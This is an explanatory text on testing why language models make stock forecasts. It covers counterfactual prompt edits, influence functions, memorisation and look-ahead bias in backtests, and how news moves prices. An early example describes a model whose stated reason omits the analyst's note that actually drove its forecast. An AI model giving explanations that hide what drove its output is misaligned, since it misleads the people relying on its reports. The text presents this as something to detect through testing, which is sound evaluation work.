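2. Write down what the reason implies before making any changes. "Because the company raised its guidance" implies that the model should write "rise" less often if guidance stays the same.
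3. Change that fact in every document, including the wire story and any summary, and leave the rest alone as far as possible.
4. Run the new prompt in a fresh conversation, so that the old explanation can't affect the forecast.
5. Make some other changes that the reason implies should have little effect.
6. Compare the results with the prediction.

Suppose the model gives the reason about guidance and never mentions the analyst's note. The engineer runs each version 20 times:

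| Version of the news | Runs with "rise" |
|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 20 |
| Guidance unchanged instead of raised | 15 of 20 |
| Date of the investor call changed | 16 of 20 |
| Analyst's note removed | 6 of 20 |

Changing the guidance, the stated reason, led only to a drop from 16 to 15, which could easily be chance. Removing the note led to a drop from 16 to 6, which would rarely happen by chance. The explanation therefore gave a reason that hardly mattered and omitted the note, which had a much larger effect. She found the omission only because she also tested a document that the explanation had left out.

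A fund will usually want to know whether its model's explanations are informative in general. To find out, the engineer has to test forecasts whose explanations don't mention a given reason as well as those whose explanations do. Suppose she tests 100 forecasts made after companies raised their guidance. Removing the increase changes 45 of the 60 forecasts whose explanations mention guidance and 30 of the 40 whose explanations don't. Both rates are 75%, so the model often relies on guidance, but its explanations don't help the fund tell which forecasts rely on it.

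A reason can also be partly right. Suppose the model writes that the shares should rise because higher guidance shows strong demand for pumps, and removing the increase changes the forecast. The guidance therefore mattered, but the model may not have connected it with demand. To test this, the engineer can keep the new earnings figure and edit the release to attribute the increase to a one-off tax benefit. If the model still predicts a rise just as often, the forecast probably depended on the higher figure, regardless of its cause.

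## News and outcomes remembered from training

A forecast that depends on the new guidance figure in Ostrey's press release also depends on what the model learned in training. The model learned from other text that shares tend to rise after such announcements. In a test on an old press release, the training text may also include reports of what the shares did next. Editing the prompt can't remove what the model learned, because it is stored in the model's weights.

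### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training document's effect on a model's forecasts is to retrain the model without the document and compare the forecasts. *Influence functions* estimate this effect without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied this idea from 1970s statistics to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

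Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its *loss* on document z, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all N documents. Let f be the output of interest, such as the logit of "rise". The influence of document m on f is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(zₘ, θ)

- ∇L(zₘ, θ) is the gradient of the loss on document m. Training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
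- H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place.
- ∇f(θ)ᵀ converts the remaining movement of the parameters into a change in the output.

Dividing the influence by N, the number of training documents, estimates the effect of adding another copy of the document. Removing a copy has an estimated effect of the same size with the opposite sign. Suppose a model has one parameter, the document's gradient is −0.8, H is 4 and the gradient of the output f is 2. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.8) = 0.4, so with 1,000 training documents, removing this one lowers f by about 0.0004. If H were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large.

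For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries. The formula also assumes that training reached a single lowest point, but developers usually stop earlier, and many parameter settings may fit equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI, where G is a simpler matrix called the Gauss-Newton Hessian and λ is a small positive number that guarantees the sum has an inverse. They also approximated this inverse, covered only one type of layer and searched only part of the training data.

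After these substitutions, the score instead approximates how the output would shift if the parameters moved slightly to fit the document better. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found influence functions a poor match for actual retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence functions, because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

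In one early test, the prompt asked two models to consent to being shut down. The passages that most influenced the 810-million-parameter model's answer only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene about a spaceship's computer. Influence on an output was usually spread over many passages, so a single source was unlikely.

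A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If this holds for financial news, "Ostrey raised its guidance and its shares rose" would affect a forecast made from a press release much more than "Ostrey's shares rose after it raised its guidance". Market reports often put the price move first, so some of the articles that seem most relevant might have had little effect.

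### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to a vector of 65,536 numbers and scales it to a length of one, so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate. A passage scores highly if its vector points in a similar direction to the vector for the question and answer. The compressed index took up 87 terabytes.

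The researchers used about 5,400 facts to compare TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model being studied. They used an entailment model to check whether any of the top ten passages from each method stated the fact. To measure influence, they gave the model being studied one extra training step on each passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts stated in a top-ten passage | Average rise in the answer's probability |
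|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The passages that best supported a fact were often not the ones that most affected the model's recall of it. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed the city partly from the name. Other passages appeared to be noise, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

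The influence test favours TrackStar because its extra training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again at the end of training. If the model learned a fact early from hundreds of articles, those articles may have only small gradients by then, so they can score low. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's much larger models.

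The proper check is still to remove the documents, retrain the model with the same settings and compare the forecasts. Two training runs can differ by chance, so an engineer would also need runs with the same number of random documents removed. Repeating a large model's full training takes too much computation, so Chang and colleagues used the extra training step instead.

Retraining without selected articles can be practical for the last stage of training. A fund that has fine-tuned a model on 20,000 financial articles could repeat the fine-tuning without the 40 that mention Ostrey. If the forecast changes more than it does when random articles are left out instead, those 40 articles affected it as a group. If it doesn't change, the same news may have been in the model's original training data.

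### What verbatim reproduction proves

News publishers suing AI companies have alleged that models reproduced their articles almost word for word. Such reproduction is stronger evidence than the phrase matches OLMoTrace finds, if the text is long and distinctive and the model had no copy in its prompt or through a search tool. Chance can't plausibly explain a model reproducing 200 consecutive words of an Ostrey story. The model's training data must have contained that text in some form, and its weights must hold enough information to reproduce it.

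The reproduction doesn't show which copy the model learned from. The text could have come from the agency's website, a newspaper that republished the story or a forum post that quoted it. If the 200 words also appear in Ostrey's press release, the model may never have been trained on the agency's version. Reproducing a sentence that the agency's reporter added would be better evidence that it was.

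The reproduction also does not show that the article affected any other output. A model might reproduce Ostrey's February release when prompted with its first paragraph, yet base Thursday's forecast on a pattern it learned from other companies' news.

A publisher that can no longer extract its article from a model can't conclude that the model has forgotten the information or stopped using it. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) tested ways of suppressing unwanted knowledge. Helper models that use only three-word sequences seemed most useful for preventing recitation, but they failed almost completely on a benchmark with more complex questions.

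### Backtests on news with a known ending

Funds usually *backtest* a forecasting model, meaning they test it on past news, before they trade on its predictions. Suppose that two years after Ostrey's announcement, a fund tests a newer language model on the same press release. The model's training data may include reports that the shares rose on Thursday. If it writes "rise", the fund can't tell whether the model inferred this from the release or remembered the outcome. This problem, called look-ahead bias, can make a model look profitable even if it is useless for forecasting.

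Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic data, giving it little more than the name of the series and the date. They also showed it a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so later dates served as a comparison:

| Test | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
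|---|---|---|
| Average error, daily close of the S&P 500 | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Average error, US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Correct year for a day's headlines | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Exact date for a day's headlines | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The fall in accuracy at the cutoff is strong evidence of memorisation. The later dating accuracy of 7.9% is far too high for random guessing, although the researchers describe it as essentially that. Some headlines may have revealed the date, for example by mentioning an election.

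A model may remember a fact even if it fails to give it when asked. When asked for Apple's month-end share prices, GPT-4o was wrong by 36% on average, but by only 6% when the prompt included the prices from the two previous months. Most of that improvement requires no memory, since last month's price is a good guess for this month's, and the error with earlier prices in the prompt was just as small for months after the training cutoff. Better evidence of memory is that the earlier prices also helped GPT-4o get the direction of the price change right more often, in 84% of months instead of 73%.

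*Training leakage* means that the texts in a researcher's test were also in the model's training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework, proposes managing it through the choice of model and research design. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point to the wider problem that a model can learn how a story ended from later articles, even if the original was never in its training data. Checking whether Ostrey's release was in the training data would therefore miss a market report from the following day.

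The bias also affects tasks other than forecasting. Extracting the guidance figure from a release is fairly safe, because the correct answer is the same whatever happened later. Judging whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic is riskier, because a model trained on reports of the 2008 crisis may read the article differently. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found signs of memorised economic data in the vectors that models produce from text, so using vectors instead of written answers doesn't avoid the problem.

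Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't help much. GPT-4o was told to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its real training cutoff, accuracy was 40%, although that figure covers at most six quarters.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no such instruction can reveal how the model would have forecast without the later data. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecast or a reproduction of what people believed at the time. They recommend testing only on news from after the cutoff, with a large enough sample. With 50 forecasts, chance alone can move measured accuracy by 14 percentage points in either direction, so a small sample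 can hide a large drop.

### Masking company names

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tried to hide companies' identities from GPT-3.5 by using a program to replace each company's name, and up to 20 of its products, with "Blahblahblah" in news headlines. GPT-3.5 rated the original and masked headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They then simulated buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news, holding each position for about a day and ignoring trading costs.

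The researchers used headlines that they had collected from the web and headlines from Thomson Reuters about companies in the S&P 500. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The table gives average daily returns in basis points:

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Within training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
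| Web | After training period | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training period | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Within the training period, the masked headlines were more profitable than the originals, even though look-ahead bias should have favored the originals. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a *distraction effect*, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with how it reads the company's news. For example, a model might rate the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" as good news because Google did well in 2019.

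The comparison measures only the net effect of distraction and look-ahead bias, which can be hard to separate. When a headline about Pfizer's $160 billion agreement to buy Allergan named both companies, GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan's shares. It rated the news as good when the program masked Allergan's name but not Pfizer's. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. Trading on the original rating would have lost money over a day, but that rating may have come from training data about the deal's later collapse.

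Glasserman and Lin attribute part of the masked headlines' advantage to overconfidence. When GPT-3.5 misjudged an original Thomson Reuters headline but rated the masked version neutral, the average loss was 138 basis points. When it misjudged the masked version but rated the original neutral, the average loss was 91 basis points. Overconfidence explains the results for web headlines less well. The corresponding losses were 242 and 97 basis points, but the second kind of error was twelve times as common and therefore produced a larger total loss.

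Masked companies can also remain recognisable. One of Glasserman and Lin's masked headlines still mentioned the game "Halo Infinite", which points to Microsoft. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of earnings calls more thoroughly, removing names, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still identified one call as the furniture company Ethan Allen's for the first quarter of 2018, and it named the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. A small pump maker would probably be harder to recognise, but even when the model can't name the company, it may have other clues to what happened next.

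### Models trained up to a date

A safer way to hide later events from a model is to leave them out of its training data. A *point-in-time model* for 2015 learns only from text published by the end of that year, so a fund can test it on news from 2016. The texts must have reliable dates, because a web page dated 2015 may contain a correction added later.

Models trained only on older text are likely to be weaker than the best current ones. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) say that training a frontier-quality model just for backtests would probably cost too much. They add that developers collected much of today's training text only recently, so there may not be enough older text for a historical model of similar quality. If a model trained on text up to 2015 forecasts badly, the reason may be its limited training rather than a lack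 of useful information in the news.

Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, raise a further objection, which they call technological look-ahead bias. A 2015 model built today relies on methods that nobody had in 2015. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and the equipment to train a frontier model did not exist until the 2020s.

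How much this matters depends on what the fund wants to know. Modern methods contain no information about whether Ostrey's shares rose, so a point-in-time model can still show that the news contained useful information. But the test can't show how much a fund could have earned at the time. If many investors had owned such a model in 2016, their trades would have moved prices and might have removed the profit. Koijen and Levy avoid both kinds of bias by testing models live on new earnings announcements.

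### Making a model forget

Researchers have also tried to remove later knowledge from existing models. Merchant and Levy use two small models, one fine-tuned on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. The difference between them adjusts the large model's probability for each possible next token:

adjusted probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

P is the large model's probability, p is the probability from the small model that learned the unwanted information, and q is the probability from the small model that learned the rest. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment.

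Suppose the large model gives "rise" a probability of 0.8 and "fall" 0.2. The small model that saw later news gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the one that did not gives 0.5 for each. With α at 1, the adjusted probability of "rise" is 0.63. With α at 2, it is 0.42, so the forecast switches to "fall". A large model trained without the later news might have predicted something different from either adjusted value.

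Merchant and Levy warn about such overcorrection in financial tests. If people at the time gave a recession a 20% chance, a model that has forgotten too much will give it a lower one. On standard benchmarks, researchers can choose α by comparing the adjusted model with one retrained without the unwanted text, and the best value was about 1.5. A fund has no retrained model for comparison, so it can't know whether 1.5 suits Ostrey.

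The 2025 study tested the method on 41 company takeovers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorised. The prompt set the date at the end of the year before the takeover and asked which companies the buyer might consider. The adjustment significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real target. With the version in the formula, Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.9 to 77.6. But making a model forget 41 takeovers is a much smaller task than making it forget everything after a certain date. The method also became unreliable when the small models predicted an answer in a different format.

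A model fine-tuned to forget information can also still hold it, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that outputs alone can't show whether it does. Merchant and Levy partly addressed this in 2026 by building the adjustment into a single model and repeatedly prompting it for the forgotten material. It produced no more of that material than the retrained model did, but they tested this on a benchmark, not on years of financial news.

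*Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) instead describes changing a model's internal calculations. The researchers found patterns in the model's hidden states associated with attention to dates. Strengthening these patterns reduced look-ahead bias, but strengthening them too much damaged the model's general quality. The researchers don't consider this a complete solution and recommend combining several methods at moderate strength.

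### Four runs of the same release

An engineer can look for memory in her own backtest by changing what the model receives. She takes the newer model, whose training data extends past the Thursday after Ostrey's announcement, and turns off web search. She then runs four versions of the prompt 100 times each:

1. The intact release.
2. The release with names, products, places and dates masked, but the guidance figures unchanged.
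3. The release with its real name and date but altered figures, so that guidance falls from $3.00 to $2.60 instead of rising to $3.40. She changes the surrounding words to match.
4. No release, only a question about whether Ostrey's shares rose or fell on that Thursday.

These invented results show how many times the model might answer "rise":

| What the model relies on | Intact | Masked | Altered | No text |
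|---|---|---|---|---|
| The news in the release | 80 | 78 | 20 | 50 |
| Memory of that Thursday | 96 | 52 | 94 | 95 |
| A good opinion of Ostrey | 75 | 50 | 72 | 74 |
| Recognition of the release | 95 | 94 | 25 | 50 |
| News and memory together | 92 | 78 | 55 | 75 |

A model that relies on the news gives the same forecast when Ostrey's name is removed and the opposite forecast when the guidance is reversed. Without a release, its forecast favors neither outcome.

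A model that has memorised how Ostrey's share price moved on Thursday needs only the company's name and the date to answer. It still answers "rise" after the engineer changes the guidance to a cut, because it isn't using the figures. A model that is biased towards Ostrey may do the same, so the engineer also asks about 50 other dates without supplying any news. If the answers match the actual rises and falls, the model has memorised the share price. If nearly all of them are "rise", it is biased towards the company.

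Recognition is harder to detect. The model may identify the masked release from its figures and wording and then recall what followed. Altering the figures prevents this recognition, so the results look much like those of a model that relies on the news. The engineer can instead make a smaller change, from $3.40 to $3.45, and rephrase the text without changing its meaning. A model that relies on the news should still answer "rise" about 80 times, while one that had recognised the release should become less certain. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering companies' financial statements reduced a model's accuracy to chance, which its authors took as a sign of memorisation. Altered accounts may also stop making sense, so the new figures have to be consistent with each other.

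If the model uses both news and memory, subtracting one column from another doesn't give each source's share. Either source alone may be enough for the model to predict "rise", just as the press release and the wire story could replace each other in the earlier example. The altered version shows which source the model tends to follow when the two conflict.

A forecast may also get worse after masking because the model has lost background that an analyst would have known at the time. Ostrey's name, for example, may tell the model that the company makes pumps and usually sets cautious guidance. The engineer can add this background to the masked release without identifying the company. If the forecast recovers, masking had removed useful context.

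One release isn't enough to show whether a whole backtest is reliable, because a model with no knowledge will guess the direction correctly about half the time. The engineer should repeat the four runs on several hundred releases, including many that preceded a fall, and on a similar group from after the cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model's apparent skill depends on memorisation. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes a measure called Lookahead Propensity, which uses token probabilities to estimate how familiar a text is to the model and then compares familiarity with accuracy. If forecasts are much better on familiar texts, the model may be remembering outcomes. However, familiar texts also tend to be about large companies, whose shares may be easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

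The results also affect attributions calculated in a backtest. The release may score near zero because the newer model learned Thursday's outcome in training. The same model may still depend heavily on Ostrey's next release, because it can't have learned an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

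## Whether the news moved the market

Suppose the engineer has shown that her model's forecast depended on the raised guidance, and Ostrey's shares then rose 5% on Thursday. She still has to find out why they rose. Newspaper reporters explain the day's trading every evening, and economists have been checking their explanations for decades.

### Explanations written after the close

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, listed the 50 largest one-day moves in US share prices since 1946 next to the reasons the *New York Times* gave for them. They judged that the news it cited was not particularly important on most of those days. They also found that the market moved by an average of 1.46%, up or down, on days with major political and world events, compared with 0.56% across all days. Important events seem to move prices, but very large moves often came on days without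 one.

In that study, the economists relied on their own opinion of whether a news item was important enough to explain a fall of 5%. Baker, Bloom, Davis and Sammon replaced that opinion with a procedure, which Davis describes in *Text-Based Analyses of Stock Markets, Business Performance, and Policy Uncertainty* (2025). They count a day as a jump if the US market rises or falls by more than 2.5%, which gives nearly 1,200 jumps from 1900 to 2023, or about 3.5% of trading days. More than 45 trained readers, working from a 142-slide guide, find articles about each jump in the next day's newspapers. They record the main reason the journalist gives, where the news came from, how confident the journalist sounds and how hard the article was to classify. Several readers code each jump, and the researchers assign jumps and newspapers to them at random.

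| Reason in the newspapers | US jumps, 1900–2023 | US jumps, 1980–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic news and outlook | 23.6% | 34.7% |
| Corporate earnings and outlook | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Monetary policy | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Unknown or no explanation | 17.4% | 10.5% |

When readers disagree about the reason for a jump, the researchers keep the disagreement in the data. If half of the codings are monetary policy, the jump counts as half monetary. Agreement between readers of the same article shows only that the article was clear. Agreement between newspapers is more informative, although they may have called the same analysts. Davis gives an example of newspapers disagreeing. After one jump, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders were "left scratching their heads", which the readers coded as unknown. The *New York Times* attributed the same jump mainly to good news about consumer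 spending, which they coded as macroeconomic.

The bottom row of the table is therefore the share of jumps for which newspapers offered no explanation. The share they explained wrongly could be much larger, and this method can't measure it. Davis is careful to describe the results as perceptions of what moved the market.

The figures imply that about 21% of US jumps before 1980 had no explanation, twice the later share, and Davis concludes that jumps have become more grounded in news that people can readily identify. That may be right, but reporters also have far more data releases to mention and analysts to quote than they did in 1910, which alone would reduce the number of articles that give no reason.

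The study also found that among US market jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy or government spending, rises outnumber falls by 2.3 to 1, and such rises are more likely after the market has fallen for three months. Davis suggests that authorities try to produce good news when markets are weak, and usually succeed. But some of this pattern, too, could come from how reporters choose among the day's stories. A reporter who has to explain a sharp rise will look for good news, and in the weeks after a crash a central bank or government is nearly always promising support.

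### Jumps explained by a language model

A language model can look for the news behind market moves, as a reporter does, but for thousands of jumps and over much shorter intervals. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (He, 2025) looked for jumps in 15-minute periods between September 1997 and May 2020, using futures prices to cover the hours when the stock exchange is closed. A period counted as a jump if the market moved by at least 0.5% and by roughly three standard deviations or more, given recent volatility and the time of day. The study then gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, every Dow Jones Newswires headline from the same 15 minutes, sometimes hundreds of them. The prompt stated whether the market had risen or fallen and by how much, and asked what was likely causing the jump. The model could return an empty list if nothing seemed plausible.

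It named at least one headline for more than 88% of jumps. He takes this as a sign that public information, rather than private trading, triggers most jumps in the overall market, and notes that the figure is close to the newspaper study's.

The two studies agree much less about the causes. International market spillovers are He's largest category, with a third of the jumps, while foreign stock markets account for only about 1% of US jumps in the newspaper coding. These results don't contradict each other, because the samples differ a lot (more than nine in ten of He's jumps happened outside trading hours). But a spillover is also a weak explanation. If US futures fall because shares in Tokyo fell, we still need to know why shares in Tokyo fell.

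The 88% has a more basic problem. A model that is given the market's rise and 200 headlines to search will often find one that fits, whether or not it mattered. Human writers can do this too. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb recalls two Bloomberg headlines published half an hour apart on the day of Saddam Hussein's capture, one linking the capture to a rise in US government bonds and the other to a fall.

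The 88% should be compared with the result of a *placebo* test, which runs the same procedure on periods without a jump. The researcher would pick quiet 15-minute periods at the same times of day, with about as many headlines, and tell the model that the market had moved by 0.8%. The test has to include this false claim because it measures how often the model explains a move it has been told about.

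Let q be the share of quiet periods for which the model names a cause, and c the share of real jumps whose cause is among the headlines. If the model always names something when the real cause is there, and otherwise does so at the rate q, then

0.88 = c + (1 − c) × q, so c = (0.88 − q) / (1 − q)

If q is 20%, about 85% of jumps have a cause in the headlines. That share falls to 60% if q is 70%, and to 20% if q is 85%. Without q, then, the 88% is compatible with almost any share. Another good check would be to reverse the direction of a real jump in the prompt. If the model explains an invented fall as readily as the actual rise, its explanation of the rise is weak evidence of what caused it.

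As a placebo test, he compared trading strategies built from the model's topics (macroeconomic news, company news and so on) with 20 strategies in which each jump had a random topic. The model's topics gave a Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, of 0.84. The random ones averaged 0.24, and the best reached 0.66. This is decent evidence that the topics group together jumps that affect shares in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the headline the model picked caused the jump. DeepSeek-R1 also learned from text written long after 2020, so for famous days it may be repeating what newspapers reported.

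### Live predictions from earnings calls

Koijen and Levy tested whether language models could predict a return, which is harder than explaining a known one. They used transcripts of earnings calls, on which a company's managers discuss the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions. The models read each transcript as it became available and predicted the share's reaction over about a day. This live design rules out look-ahead bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the test covered three leading models and nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025. LeCompte's *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs* gives the exact number of announcements as 1,849.

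Without special preparation, the models reached an R-squared of 11% to 16%, and the earnings surprise and the model's reading each added information the other lacked. When the transcripts were replaced with summaries about 28 times shorter, the R-squared was only slightly lower, at 11% to 15%.

Koijen and Levy then tried two ways of letting a model learn from its mistakes without retraining it. One, GEPA, rewrites the prompt based on past successes and failures. The other, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), keeps a rulebook in the prompt and adds to it as results come in. ACE worked better. The researchers' July 2026 slides give an R-squared of about 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, with 19% in brackets.

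The Koijen and Levy abstract describes an improvement from 8% to close to 20%, while Chicago Booth's account of the study gives 5% and 17%. The 5% figure is for the earnings surprise alone. According to the University of Chicago's *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, adding what else researchers have learned over the years raises it only a little, and Koijen puts the total at 8%.

These are good results for a difficult problem, but they leave more than 80% of the variation unexplained. If announcement-day returns have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, an R-squared of 17% means a typical error of 8 × √0.83, or about 7.3 points. The gain from the rulebook is also small compared with the sampling error. With 1,849 announcements, an R-squared of 17% is uncertain by roughly three percentage points either way, although comparing two systems on the same announcements removes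 some of that noise.

A high R-squared wouldn't show what moved the shares either. Many companies publish their results an hour or more before the call, and the shares start to react at once. An analyst who has just watched Ostrey's shares fall 6% may ask more hostile questions, and managers may sound defensive. The transcript would then help a model explain the return partly because the earlier price move had affected what people said on the call.

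### Reading the rulebook

The learned rules are in plain English, which is much of their appeal. GEPA's central instruction was to assume that good news is already in the price, so a company reporting record profits should get a neutral score. ACE produced more specific rules. For example, if a company isn't yet profitable and its revenue is growing by more than 30% a year but its losses aren't shrinking, the model should give it a low score, between 0.10 and 0.20.

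Such rules may not reveal much about investors. GEPA cut the average squared error in training by about 30% but did little for the share of variation explained. Koijen and Levy say it mainly removed bias. Suppose a model's predictions are all 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 from each one makes them much more accurate on average, but the model is no better at identifying which companies will do well. An instruction to give good news less weight could work the same way. Investors may well behave as the rule describes, but the improvement could come from correcting one model's tendency to predict too high.

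The engineer can easily test the total effect of a rulebook by running the same announcements with and without it in the prompt and comparing the R-squared. She should also try a rulebook of the same length that ACE learned from shuffled returns, because a long list of warnings might change the predictions regardless of its content.

The R-squared figures don't show how a single rule affected a single prediction. Suppose the model scores a loss-making company at 0.15 and cites the rule above. It might have given the same score without the rule, because its training text includes many articles about companies that grow without making money. She can delete the rule and rerun the prediction, but other rules about losses or disappointing growth could take its place, as the wire story did for the press release.

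Some of the rules also look too specific to be general knowledge. One applies when record margins include one-off benefits, equipment has broken down or supplies have been disrupted, and a major region's sales are falling by more than 15%. That reads like a description of one or two past announcements. To find out whether it holds more widely, researchers would have to wait for new companies that meet the conditions and compare them with similar companies that don't. Chicago Booth reports that Koijen and Levy hope researchers will treat the explanations as hypotheses to test.

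### When the company predicts its own news

Even a perfect record of which words accompany which returns can mislead, because different kinds of companies use different words. Suppose 100 small companies and 100 large ones publish good results. The small companies' shares rise 3% and the large companies' 1%, regardless of how the releases are worded. But 80 of the small companies call their results "transformational", and only 20 of the large ones do. Shares of companies that use the word therefore rise 2.6% on average, against 1.4% for the rest. A model trained only on the text would associate the word with an extra 1.2 percentage points of return, although company size accounts for the whole difference.

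Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, measured how predictable news text is. They converted 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into vectors of 4,096 numbers and averaged the vectors for each company and month. A company's industry and standard characteristics, such as its size and recent returns, predicted about 10% of the variation in these averages. Swedroe, in *The Stock Market Doesn't Know How to Read the News*, reports that industry alone accounts for about 8%. News topics differ by industry, with drug companies getting stories about clinical trials and banks getting stories about loans.

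The part they couldn't predict they call "pure news":

article vector = part predicted from the company's characteristics + pure news

Pure news, the text that remained once the researchers took the characteristics out, predicted future returns much better than the raw text did. The predictable part of the text did little to predict returns. A strategy based on pure news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the best of the well-known strategies they tested it against. The gap was narrower among larger companies, at 1.4 against 0.9.

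So the study shows that the contributions of text and company characteristics are mixed, which can make the text's contribution look smaller or larger than it is. It doesn't show that credit for text usually belongs to the characteristics. But Didisheim and colleagues do find that predictions from raw text overlap significantly with those from known characteristics, so anyone who credits a press release for a return should first include those characteristics in the model. This applies to Siano's and Wu and colleagues' models of press releases as much as to Koijen and Levy's.

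Pure news, meaning anything in the text that the characteristics fail to predict, isn't necessarily a cause of price moves, because some of it is about the share price itself. One topic the researchers identified is momentum and trading activity, and another is "intraday stock swings". A Reuters story headed "Ostrey shares jump" is an effect of the jump, even if its content is new.

Older evidence also weighs against crediting news with too much of the market's movement. In *R²*, Roll calculated how much of large companies' share returns he could explain, with hindsight, from economic influences and the returns of other shares in the same industry. The average was about 35% for monthly returns and 20% for daily ones. Leaving out the dates around news reports made little difference to these figures, though it should have raised them a good deal if company news caused most of the remaining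 movement. Either much of that movement was not caused by public news, or the financial press missed the news or reported it late.

### Timing to the minute

Narrowing the window removes many rival explanations. Ostrey's release came out at 16:05 and the wire story at 16:07. Suppose the shares, which also trade after hours, were flat until 16:05, rose 4% within ten seconds and barely moved again that evening. The analyst's note can't explain the timing, because it had been out since Tuesday. The wire story came out too late to have started the rise. If other pump makers' shares and the wider market didn't move, an industry-wide cause is also unlikely.

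The engineer can also compare the move with quiet periods by looking up how far the shares moved between 16:05 and 16:06 on the previous 250 evenings. If they never moved more than 0.5%, a 4% rise in the minute of the announcement is very hard to explain by chance.

Economic statistics suit this method especially well because governments fix the release times in advance. Many news stories are responses to market moves, but a report scheduled for 08:30 can't be a response to what the market did at 08:29. Of the 153 market jumps linked to specific economic indicators, 34 came with the monthly US employment report. These attributions are more trustworthy than the rest because the release time supports them independently of the language model's output.

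Many jumps are harder to explain. Davis presents minute-by-minute charts of four jumps in the US market and argues that such charts often, but not always, show the likely reason. On 18 April 2001 the market rose 3.9% after a surprise interest rate cut. On 26 December 2018 it rose 5.0%, and the readers recorded the reason as unknown.

Timing also can't separate facts that arrive together. If Ostrey's release raised guidance and announced a share buyback, the 4% can only be attributed to the release as a whole. The first minute may not contain the whole effect, either. Investors had expectations beforehand, so part of the good news may have been in the price for weeks. They may also react slowly afterwards. Didisheim and colleagues find that they often do, and that pure news still predicts returns up to 18 months later. A longer window would capture more of the effect, but it would also make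 the rival explanations harder to rule out.

### False announcements

It is hard to separate the effect of a genuine release from the effect of the event it reports, because investors might have heard about the event some other way. A hoax avoids this problem because the event it reports never happened.

On 25 August 2000, a former employee of Internet Wire, a press-release service, got it to distribute a fake release from Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment. The hoaxer had bet that Emulex's shares would fall. The release claimed that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. According to the SEC, after other news services repeated the story, the shares fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading, Emulex denied the claims, and the shares regained most of the loss by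 the close.

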